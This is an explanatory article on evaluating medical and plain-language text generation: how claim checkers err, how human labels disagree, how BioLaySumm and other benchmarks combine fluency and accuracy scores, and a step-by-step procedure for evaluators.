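Checkers with nearly equal scores can make very different errors. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability instead of text, on 495 claims from the benchmark's development data. Their balanced accuracy was 73.8% and 73.3%, which is not a significant difference, and Jev cost 187 times less. But of the 198 unsupported claims, GPT-6 Astra accepted 28 as supported and Jev accepted 46. For medical text,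 the number of unsupported claims a checker accepts matters more than its balanced accuracy.

LLM-AggreFact can't show how well any of these systems would detect an omission, because it asks only whether a document supports a given claim.

### From checking claims to estimating error rates

Developers often use a checker to estimate how many errors a system makes, and small mistakes in checking can distort that figure. Averaged over the 11 datasets, GauntletScore accepts 81.9% of supported claims and catches 77.2% of unsupported ones. Suppose it checks 1,000 claims, of which 110 are unsupported, about the rate that researchers reported for Google's AI Overviews:

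| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 85 | 25 | 110 |
| Supported claims | 161 | 729 | 890 |
| Total | 246 | 754 | 1,000 |

The checker would report an error rate of 25% when the true rate was 11%, and only about a third of its flags would be right. If its own error rates are known, an evaluator can correct the estimate:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

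Here that is (0.246 − 0.181) ÷ (0.772 − 0.181), which is 0.11. This corrects the overall rate but doesn't show which flags are wrong. It also needs the checker's error rates for the kind of text being evaluated, and these vary widely.

Godbole and Jia found that all five checkers had a balanced accuracy between 68% and 72% on a set of summaries of media interviews, yet some overestimated the share of unsupported claims and others underestimated it. GPT-4 Turbo's estimate for one system was 12.9 percentage points too low. Its worst estimate of the share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim was 29.8 points too low, because mistakes on individual claims compounded.

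The checkers also flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia took every claim that GPT-4 Turbo or Bespoke-MiniCheck flagged and calculated the share that both flagged. If two checkers each flag ten claims and have six in common, that share is 6/14, or 43%. The actual share was below 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets (they had split one of the original 11 into four), although the two checkers had almost the same average score. A developer who studied only one checker's flags would therefore see a biased sample of the system's errors.

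The checkers ranked systems more reliably than they estimated error rates, but they still made mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of pairs of systems and Bespoke-MiniCheck 20%, either by reporting a significant difference that was absent from the human labels or by missing a real one. Neither ranked a significantly worse system above a better one. Godbole and Jia recommend checking a sample of each new kind of text by hand and using it to reset the threshold at which the checker accepts a claim.

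### How reliable are the human labels?

A checker's score also depends on the labels, and people disagree about them. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports a test in which two graduate students independently labelled 200 claims as factual or not and agreed on 73%. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, agreed with one student on 76.5% and with the other on 77%. This supports using the model in place of a single student, but it also means that nobody's labels were a firm standard. In the study by Ramesh and colleagues, however, the students agreed with each other much better than with the checking model.

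Atasoy and colleagues reviewed cases in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and the original human label did not all agree. When both models had contradicted the human label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one set of news summaries and 55 of 63 from another. Some of the checkers' apparent errors are therefore probably errors in the benchmark's labels. The review may overstate how many, because the two reviewers were among the paper's authors, saw the models' reasons before deciding, and counted the models' verdicts as votes when they couldn't agree.

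Revising the labels over several rounds seems to work better than labelling once. *DeepFact* (2026), a benchmark for long AI-written research reports, let experts and checking systems challenge its labels and updated them when the evidence justified it. After three further rounds, the experts' accuracy reached 90.9%. On the finished benchmark, the project's own checker was right about 83.4% of claims, 14.3 percentage points better than the best earlier system built for such reports.

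## How should scores for fluency and accuracy be combined?

After measuring ease of reading and accuracy separately, an evaluator still has to decide which system is better. Four common ways of combining the scores differ in how far easier reading can make up for lower accuracy.

| Method | How it works | Trade between ease and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Put the scores on one scale and take the mean | Easier text can make up for any loss of accuracy, at a fixed rate |
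| Gate | Reject whatever falls below a minimum accuracy, then compare the rest on other scores | None below the minimum, and extra accuracy above it counts for nothing |
| Error weighting | Mark every error, give it a penalty for its severity and add up the penalties | The penalties set the rate |
| Side by side | Report every score and drop only the systems that another system beats throughout | The reader decides |

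### Averaging and the BioLaySumm ranking

BioLaySumm is an annual competition for systems that write plain-language summaries of biomedical research. As Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Overview of the BioLaySumm 2025 Shared Task on Lay Summarization*, systems in subtask 1.1 summarised 284 articles, half from PLOS journals and half from eLife. The organisers used ten automatic measures in three groups:

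- Relevance is closeness to a human-written summary, measured by ROUGE, BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore.
- Readability combines the Flesch-Kincaid, Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau formulas with LENS, a trained measure of simplification.
- Factuality combines AlignScore and SummaC, both based on entailment.

They ranked the entries in three steps:

1. Rescale each measure so that the worst entry gets 0 and the best gets 1.
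2. Average the rescaled measures within each group.
3. Average the three group scores.

For example, team CUTN_Bio had an AlignScore of 0.589. The lowest AlignScore was 0.368 and the highest was 0.881, so its rescaled score is (0.589 − 0.368) ÷ (0.881 − 0.368), or 0.43. Its SummaC score rescales to 0.18, so its factuality score is 0.31. The table gives the same calculation for eight of the 16 entries.

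| Team and published place | Relevance | Readability | Factuality | Overall | Original AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUWMIT (1st) | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.750 |
| BDA-UCM (4th) | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.691 |
| MetinOZU (5th) | 0.78 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.881 |
| MIRAGES (6th) | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.681 |
| TupiQ (7th) | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.762 |
| CUTN_Bio (9th) | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.589 |
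| SXZ (14th) | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.862 |
| x2z (16th) | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.368 |

Recalculating all 16 scores from the published table gives the organisers' order, except that 11th and 12th place swap.

CUTN_Bio wrote the easiest summaries, with an average Flesch-Kincaid grade of 10.5. MetinOZU had a grade of 16.5 but the best factuality scores, and it finished ahead overall, by 0.64 to 0.58. Without the factuality scores, CUTN_Bio would have won by 0.72 to 0.46.

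MetinOZU also needed its higher relevance score to finish ahead of CUTN_Bio, which would still win on the average of readability and factuality alone, by 0.64 to 0.57. MetinOZU scored higher on relevance because its summaries were closer to the human-written ones.

The three groups count equally, so a gain of 0.3 in readability exactly offsets a loss of 0.3 in factuality. For example, the third-placed entry, a Qwen model that the organisers trained as a baseline, could lose 0.3 in factuality if its AlignScore fell from 0.75 to 0.60 and its SummaC score from 0.64 to 0.51. Its overall score would stay the same if its grade level also fell from 12.7 to 10.8 and the other three readability measures improved in proportion.

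Individual measures can offset each other in the same way. Lowering the Flesch-Kincaid grade by one, with nothing else changed, makes up for a drop of about 0.04 in AlignScore. The random full stops that Tanprasert and Kauchak added to one system's output cut its grade by 3.6, which would make up for a drop of about 0.15. The added full stops would probably lower the LENS and relevance scores too, which would limit the gain.

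Averaging fluency and accuracy scores is reasonable when no likely error would do much harm. It is a poor choice for medical advice, because shorter sentences can raise the average even if the text reverses a warning about warfarin and endangers a patient.

### Scores that depend on the other entries

Rescaling scores against the best and worst entries also makes the trade-off between fluency and accuracy depend on which systems are entered. The last-placed entry, x2z, had by far the lowest AlignScore. Without it, the remaining AlignScores would have covered a narrower range, and BDA-UCM's factuality score would have fallen from 0.45 to 0.30. MetinOZU would then have taken fourth place from BDA-UCM, by 0.642 to 0.632.

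One extreme entry can remove most of a measure's influence on the combined score. In the 2024 competition (Goldsack, Scarton and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the BioLaySumm 2024 Shared Task on the Lay Summarization*), one of the 53 entries had a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 36.3. The other 52 had grades between 10.5 and 17.9, so they all scored between 0.71 and 1 after rescaling. A difference of one grade changed the rescaled score by 0.04, compared with 0.16 in 2025.

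The order of two systems can even change within one paper. In *Abstracts or full text?*, Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız (2026) compared small models that wrote plain-language summaries from either the abstract or the whole article. A MobileLLM-Pro model had a combined score of 0.66 and a Qwen model 0.64 in a table of six setups, but in a table of 12 setups the Qwen model had 0.74 and the MobileLLM-Pro model 0.66. The original measurements for both models were the same in the two tables.

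Evgin and colleagues also averaged all 11 of their measures directly, so each group's weight depended on how many measures it contained. Relevance and readability had four measures each and factuality had three, which gave factuality only 27% of the weight. Adding another readability formula would have reduced that share further, even if no one had decided that accuracy mattered less. BioLaySumm avoids this problem by averaging within each group first.

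The 2023 competition ranked the entries on each criterion and added up the ranks, which limits the influence of extreme scores but ignores the size of a lead. Applied to the 2025 group scores, this method would put MetinOZU joint sixth, because its large lead in factuality would count as only one place.

Multiplying the three BioLaySumm group scores, as Laban and colleagues multiplied the parts of their training reward, gives CUTN_Bio 0.14 and MetinOZU 0.12. Multiplication penalises a system most for its lowest score, which for MetinOZU is readability, so it protects accuracy only when accuracy is the lowest score.

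### Setting a minimum for accuracy

A gate makes accuracy a requirement by rejecting any entry below a minimum score. With a minimum AlignScore of 0.70, seven of the 16 entries pass: SUWMIT, the organisers' two baselines, MetinOZU, TupiQ, SXZ and an entry called "demo" with the same scores as SXZ. The other nine fail, including CUTN_Bio and MIRAGES, the two with the best readability.

The evaluator then compares the remaining entries by their other scores. The table uses the average of relevance and readability and shows how much the result depends on the minimum.

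| Minimum AlignScore | Entries that pass | Best of those entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | SUWMIT |
| 0.76 | 4 | TupiQ |
| 0.80 | 3 | MetinOZU |

A small change in the minimum can therefore decide the winner. Aard, at 0.695, and BDA-UCM, at 0.691, miss the 0.70 minimum by less than 0.01, a gap that could easily be noise. An AlignScore of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the claims are true, and 0.70 isn't inherently a safe cutoff. Godbole and Jia advise checking a sample by hand and setting the minimum from the results, which would tie it to observed accuracy.

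Requiring a minimum accuracy score isn't enough by itself, as SXZ's results show. SXZ had the second-highest AlignScore, but its relevance scores were the lowest or second lowest on all four measures. A summary can get a high AlignScore by making only a few supported statements and leaving out the main findings. Low overlap with a human-written summary doesn't prove that this happened, because good paraphrases can also share few words with it. But it is a reason for someone to read the summaries before accepting them.

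A minimum ROUGE score of 0.25 would remove SXZ and keep the other teams that passed. A second check of faithfulness would also remove SXZ, whose SummaC score of 0.528 was the fifth lowest. If entries needed an AlignScore of at least 0.70 and a SummaC score of at least 0.60, SUWMIT, MetinOZU, TupiQ and the two baselines would remain.

A gate on a system's average can also let dangerous summaries through. If 270 summaries have an AlignScore of 0.80 and 14 have 0.05, the average is still 0.76. Applying the gate to each summary would catch the 14, and the evaluator could then report the share that pass.

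### Did MetinOZU copy its way to the top?

MetninOzU's high factuality score could mean that its summaries were accurate, or that they stayed close to the wording of the source, which entailment-based measures tend to reward. Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız (2025) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and gave it only the first ten sentences of each article to summarise. Their paper, *MetninOzU at BioLaySumm2025*, doesn't settle the question because they did not measure how much of the wording the model copied.

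In a related experiment, the team had another model rewrite summaries from a similar version of the system to make them easier to read. AlignScore fell from 0.87 to 0.78 and SummaC from 0.92 to 0.69. The rewriting may have introduced errors, or the measures may have scored accurate sentences lower because they used new words. The rewritten summaries weren't clearly easier to read either, since LENS improved from 34 to 60 but the Flesch-Kincaid grade rose from 16.4 to 16.8.

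An evaluator could help separate the explanations by measuring the average length of the copied passages, as Durmus and colleagues did, and having experts judge the sentences that the system reworded.

### Weighting errors by severity

Translation evaluators often use the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework. Annotators mark each error, label its type, such as mistranslation, omission or awkward style, and rate its severity. Each error adds a penalty, and the text with the lowest total ranks best. This puts fluency and accuracy on one scale, but the evaluator has to state explicitly how many awkward phrases are as bad as one false statement.

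Choosing the penalties matters as much as choosing the minimum score for a gate. Suppose one leaflet is accurate but has six awkward phrases, and another reads perfectly but wrongly says that patients on warfarin can take ibuprofen. The penalties determine which leaflet scores higher.

| Leaflet | Minor errors | Serious errors | Total if a serious error costs 5 | Total if a serious error costs 25 |
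|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but awkward | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Smooth but false | 0 | 1 | 5 | 25 |

If a minor error loses 1 point and a serious error loses 5, the dangerous leaflet scores higher than the awkward one. Deducting 25 points for a serious error reverses the result, but 26 awkward phrases would still outweigh the false advice. An evaluator who thinks no number of awkward phrases should outweigh it needs a rule that fails any text containing one of the most serious errors, whatever its total. Dividing the total by the length of the text brings back the dilution that affects perplexity, because the same false sentence lowers the score less in a longer leaflet.

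Error weighting has a clear advantage over BioLaySumm's method because a text's total doesn't depend on the other entries. Its main drawback is the time it takes annotators. A language model can list errors faster, but the total won't include any error the model overlooks.

### Reporting the scores side by side

The last method leaves the trade open. An evaluator publishes every score and removes only a system that another system matches or beats on all of them, with a better result on at least one. On the three BioLaySumm group scores, four entries remain:

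- SUWMIT has the best relevance.
- MetinOZU has the best factuality.
- CUTN_Bio has the best readability.
- MIRAGES is more readable than SUWMIT, and more relevant and factual than CUTN_Bio.

The other 12 are poor choices for anyone who accepts the three group scores, because SUWMIT beats each of them on all three. A hospital and a science magazine could reasonably choose different systems among the remaining four. The method works less well with many scores. On the ten original measures, it rules out only Aard, RainCityNLP and x2z, since almost every other entry beats each rival on at least one measure.

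Each row in a table of fluency and accuracy scores has to describe a single system. In *Team XSZ at BioLaySumm2025*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2025) report "balanced gains", with better Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau scores than a baseline and an AlignScore of 0.862 against the baseline's 0.722. But the readability scores came from a Llama model, and the AlignScore came from a separate system that summarised articles section by section. The figures match two leaderboard entries, x2z and SXZ. Neither was balanced, since x2z had the lowest AlignScore of all the entries and SXZ had the worst Dale-Chall score.

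A table that reports several measures can also expose a misleading score. *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 1* (Bakker, Vendeville and colleagues, 2025) lists ten measures for systems that simplified medical abstracts. One system's output had a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 3.7, compared with 11.7 for the human-written versions. Its BLEU score was 0.09 out of 100, while the original, unsimplified abstracts scored 20.5. A reader who compares both columns can see that something went wrong, but the organisers sorted the table by SARI, on which this output still beat five others.

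None of the ten columns measures whether the text is true. Bakker and colleagues call existing measures "blind" to invented content, and the organisers ran a separate task for detecting it.

### Evaluations that keep the questions apart

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations that scores fluency, correctness and citation quality separately. It measures fluency with MAUVE, mainly as a sanity check, because most language models already wrote fluently and MAUVE is sensitive to length and style. The table shows scores from 0 to 100 for four systems from that time on questions with several correct short answers.

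| System | Fluency | Expected answers included | Sentences that their citations support |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | 68.4 | 26.9 | 10.6 |
| Vicuna 13B | 82.6 | 31.9 | 51.1 |
| ChatGPT | 66.6 | 40.4 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4 | 67.1 | 41.3 | 68.5 |

LLaMA 13B was slightly more fluent than GPT-4 by this measure, but its citations supported only about one sentence in ten. Averaging fluency with the other scores would have narrowed a large and important difference between the models.

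Separate scores also make cheating harder. Gao and colleagues tested two shortcuts. The first returned the top search result as the answer and cited it, and the second returned only that result's first two sentences. Both got almost perfect citation scores because the cited source contained the copied text. But the first scored low on fluency because it was much longer than a normal answer, and the second scored low on correctness because it left out too much.

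People's overall impressions were less informative. On open-ended questions from Reddit, annotators rated three versions of the systems almost equally useful, between 3.5 and 3.6 out of 5. When the annotators checked the citations, the share of sentences they supported ranged from 13.4% to 59.7%.

An evaluator can also have an AI judge rate one quality at a time. Macocco and colleagues had a judge rate only fluency. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a Claude model to screen out degenerate text before comparing writing styles. Other qualities may still affect the judge's rating, but an evaluator can test for this with pairs like Versions A and B of the warfarin advice. The judge should rate them equally when prompted for fluency, and far apart when prompted for accuracy and given the source. It should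 also give a scrambled Version A a low fluency rating.

In the radiology part of BioLaySumm 2025, systems rewrote chest X-ray reports for patients. To measure accuracy, the organisers replaced AlignScore and SummaC with two radiology tools, CheXbert and RadGraph. CheXbert labels the medical findings in a report, and RadGraph extracts clinical terms and the relations between them. A score that compares the findings with those in a reference falls when a system invents or omits a finding, so it covers some omissions that AlignScore and SummaC miss. However, both tools were designed for radiologists' language and may miss findings described in everyday words.

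The organisers still averaged the clinical scores with relevance and readability. In the track that used all four collections of reports, the Llama baseline had the best CheXbert score, 0.806, but came fourth of five. Using a measure suited to the subject can't protect readers if other scores can outweigh it in the final ranking.

### A procedure for evaluators

The evidence supports a procedure that makes serious errors disqualifying and compares ease of reading only among texts that pass.

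1. List what the reader must learn from each source before looking at any output, and mark the points where an error or omission could cause harm. Omissions were the most common fault in the chatbot answers that physicians checked.

2. Use fluency scores only to reject garbled or repetitive text, and pair perplexity with a check on variety. Fluency scores can't rank good systems when nearly all of their output reads well, as it did in the PLABA evaluation.

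3. Check every claim against the source and every point on the list against the text. Look up added definitions in a reliable reference work instead of rejecting them, because good plain-language summaries often contain them.

4. Use at least two different checkers, and have experts label a sample of the same kind of text. SXZ was near the top on AlignScore and near the bottom on SummaC. The expert labels show which checker to trust, where to set the minimum and how to correct the estimated error rate.

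5. Apply the gate to each text and report the share that pass. Reject any text with an error on a point marked as harmful, whatever its average, because one reversed warning barely changes the mean of a long leaflet.

6. Test the texts that pass on the people who will use them, with questions about the points on the list. Readers' ratings alone can miss differences in understanding, as Guo and colleagues found.

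7. Publish the scores side by side, with confidence intervals, one system per row and the same texts for every system. If someone has to choose a single winner, state the weights or the minimum in advance and show whether the winner changes when they move slightly, as it did when the minimum AlignScore went from 0.70 to 0.76.

8. Keep at least one accuracy measure out of training and selection. When Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic citation score, that score rose from 75.3 to 83.9 on the questions with several short answers. Annotators who checked the same citations found a smaller improvement, from 74.7 to 79.3.
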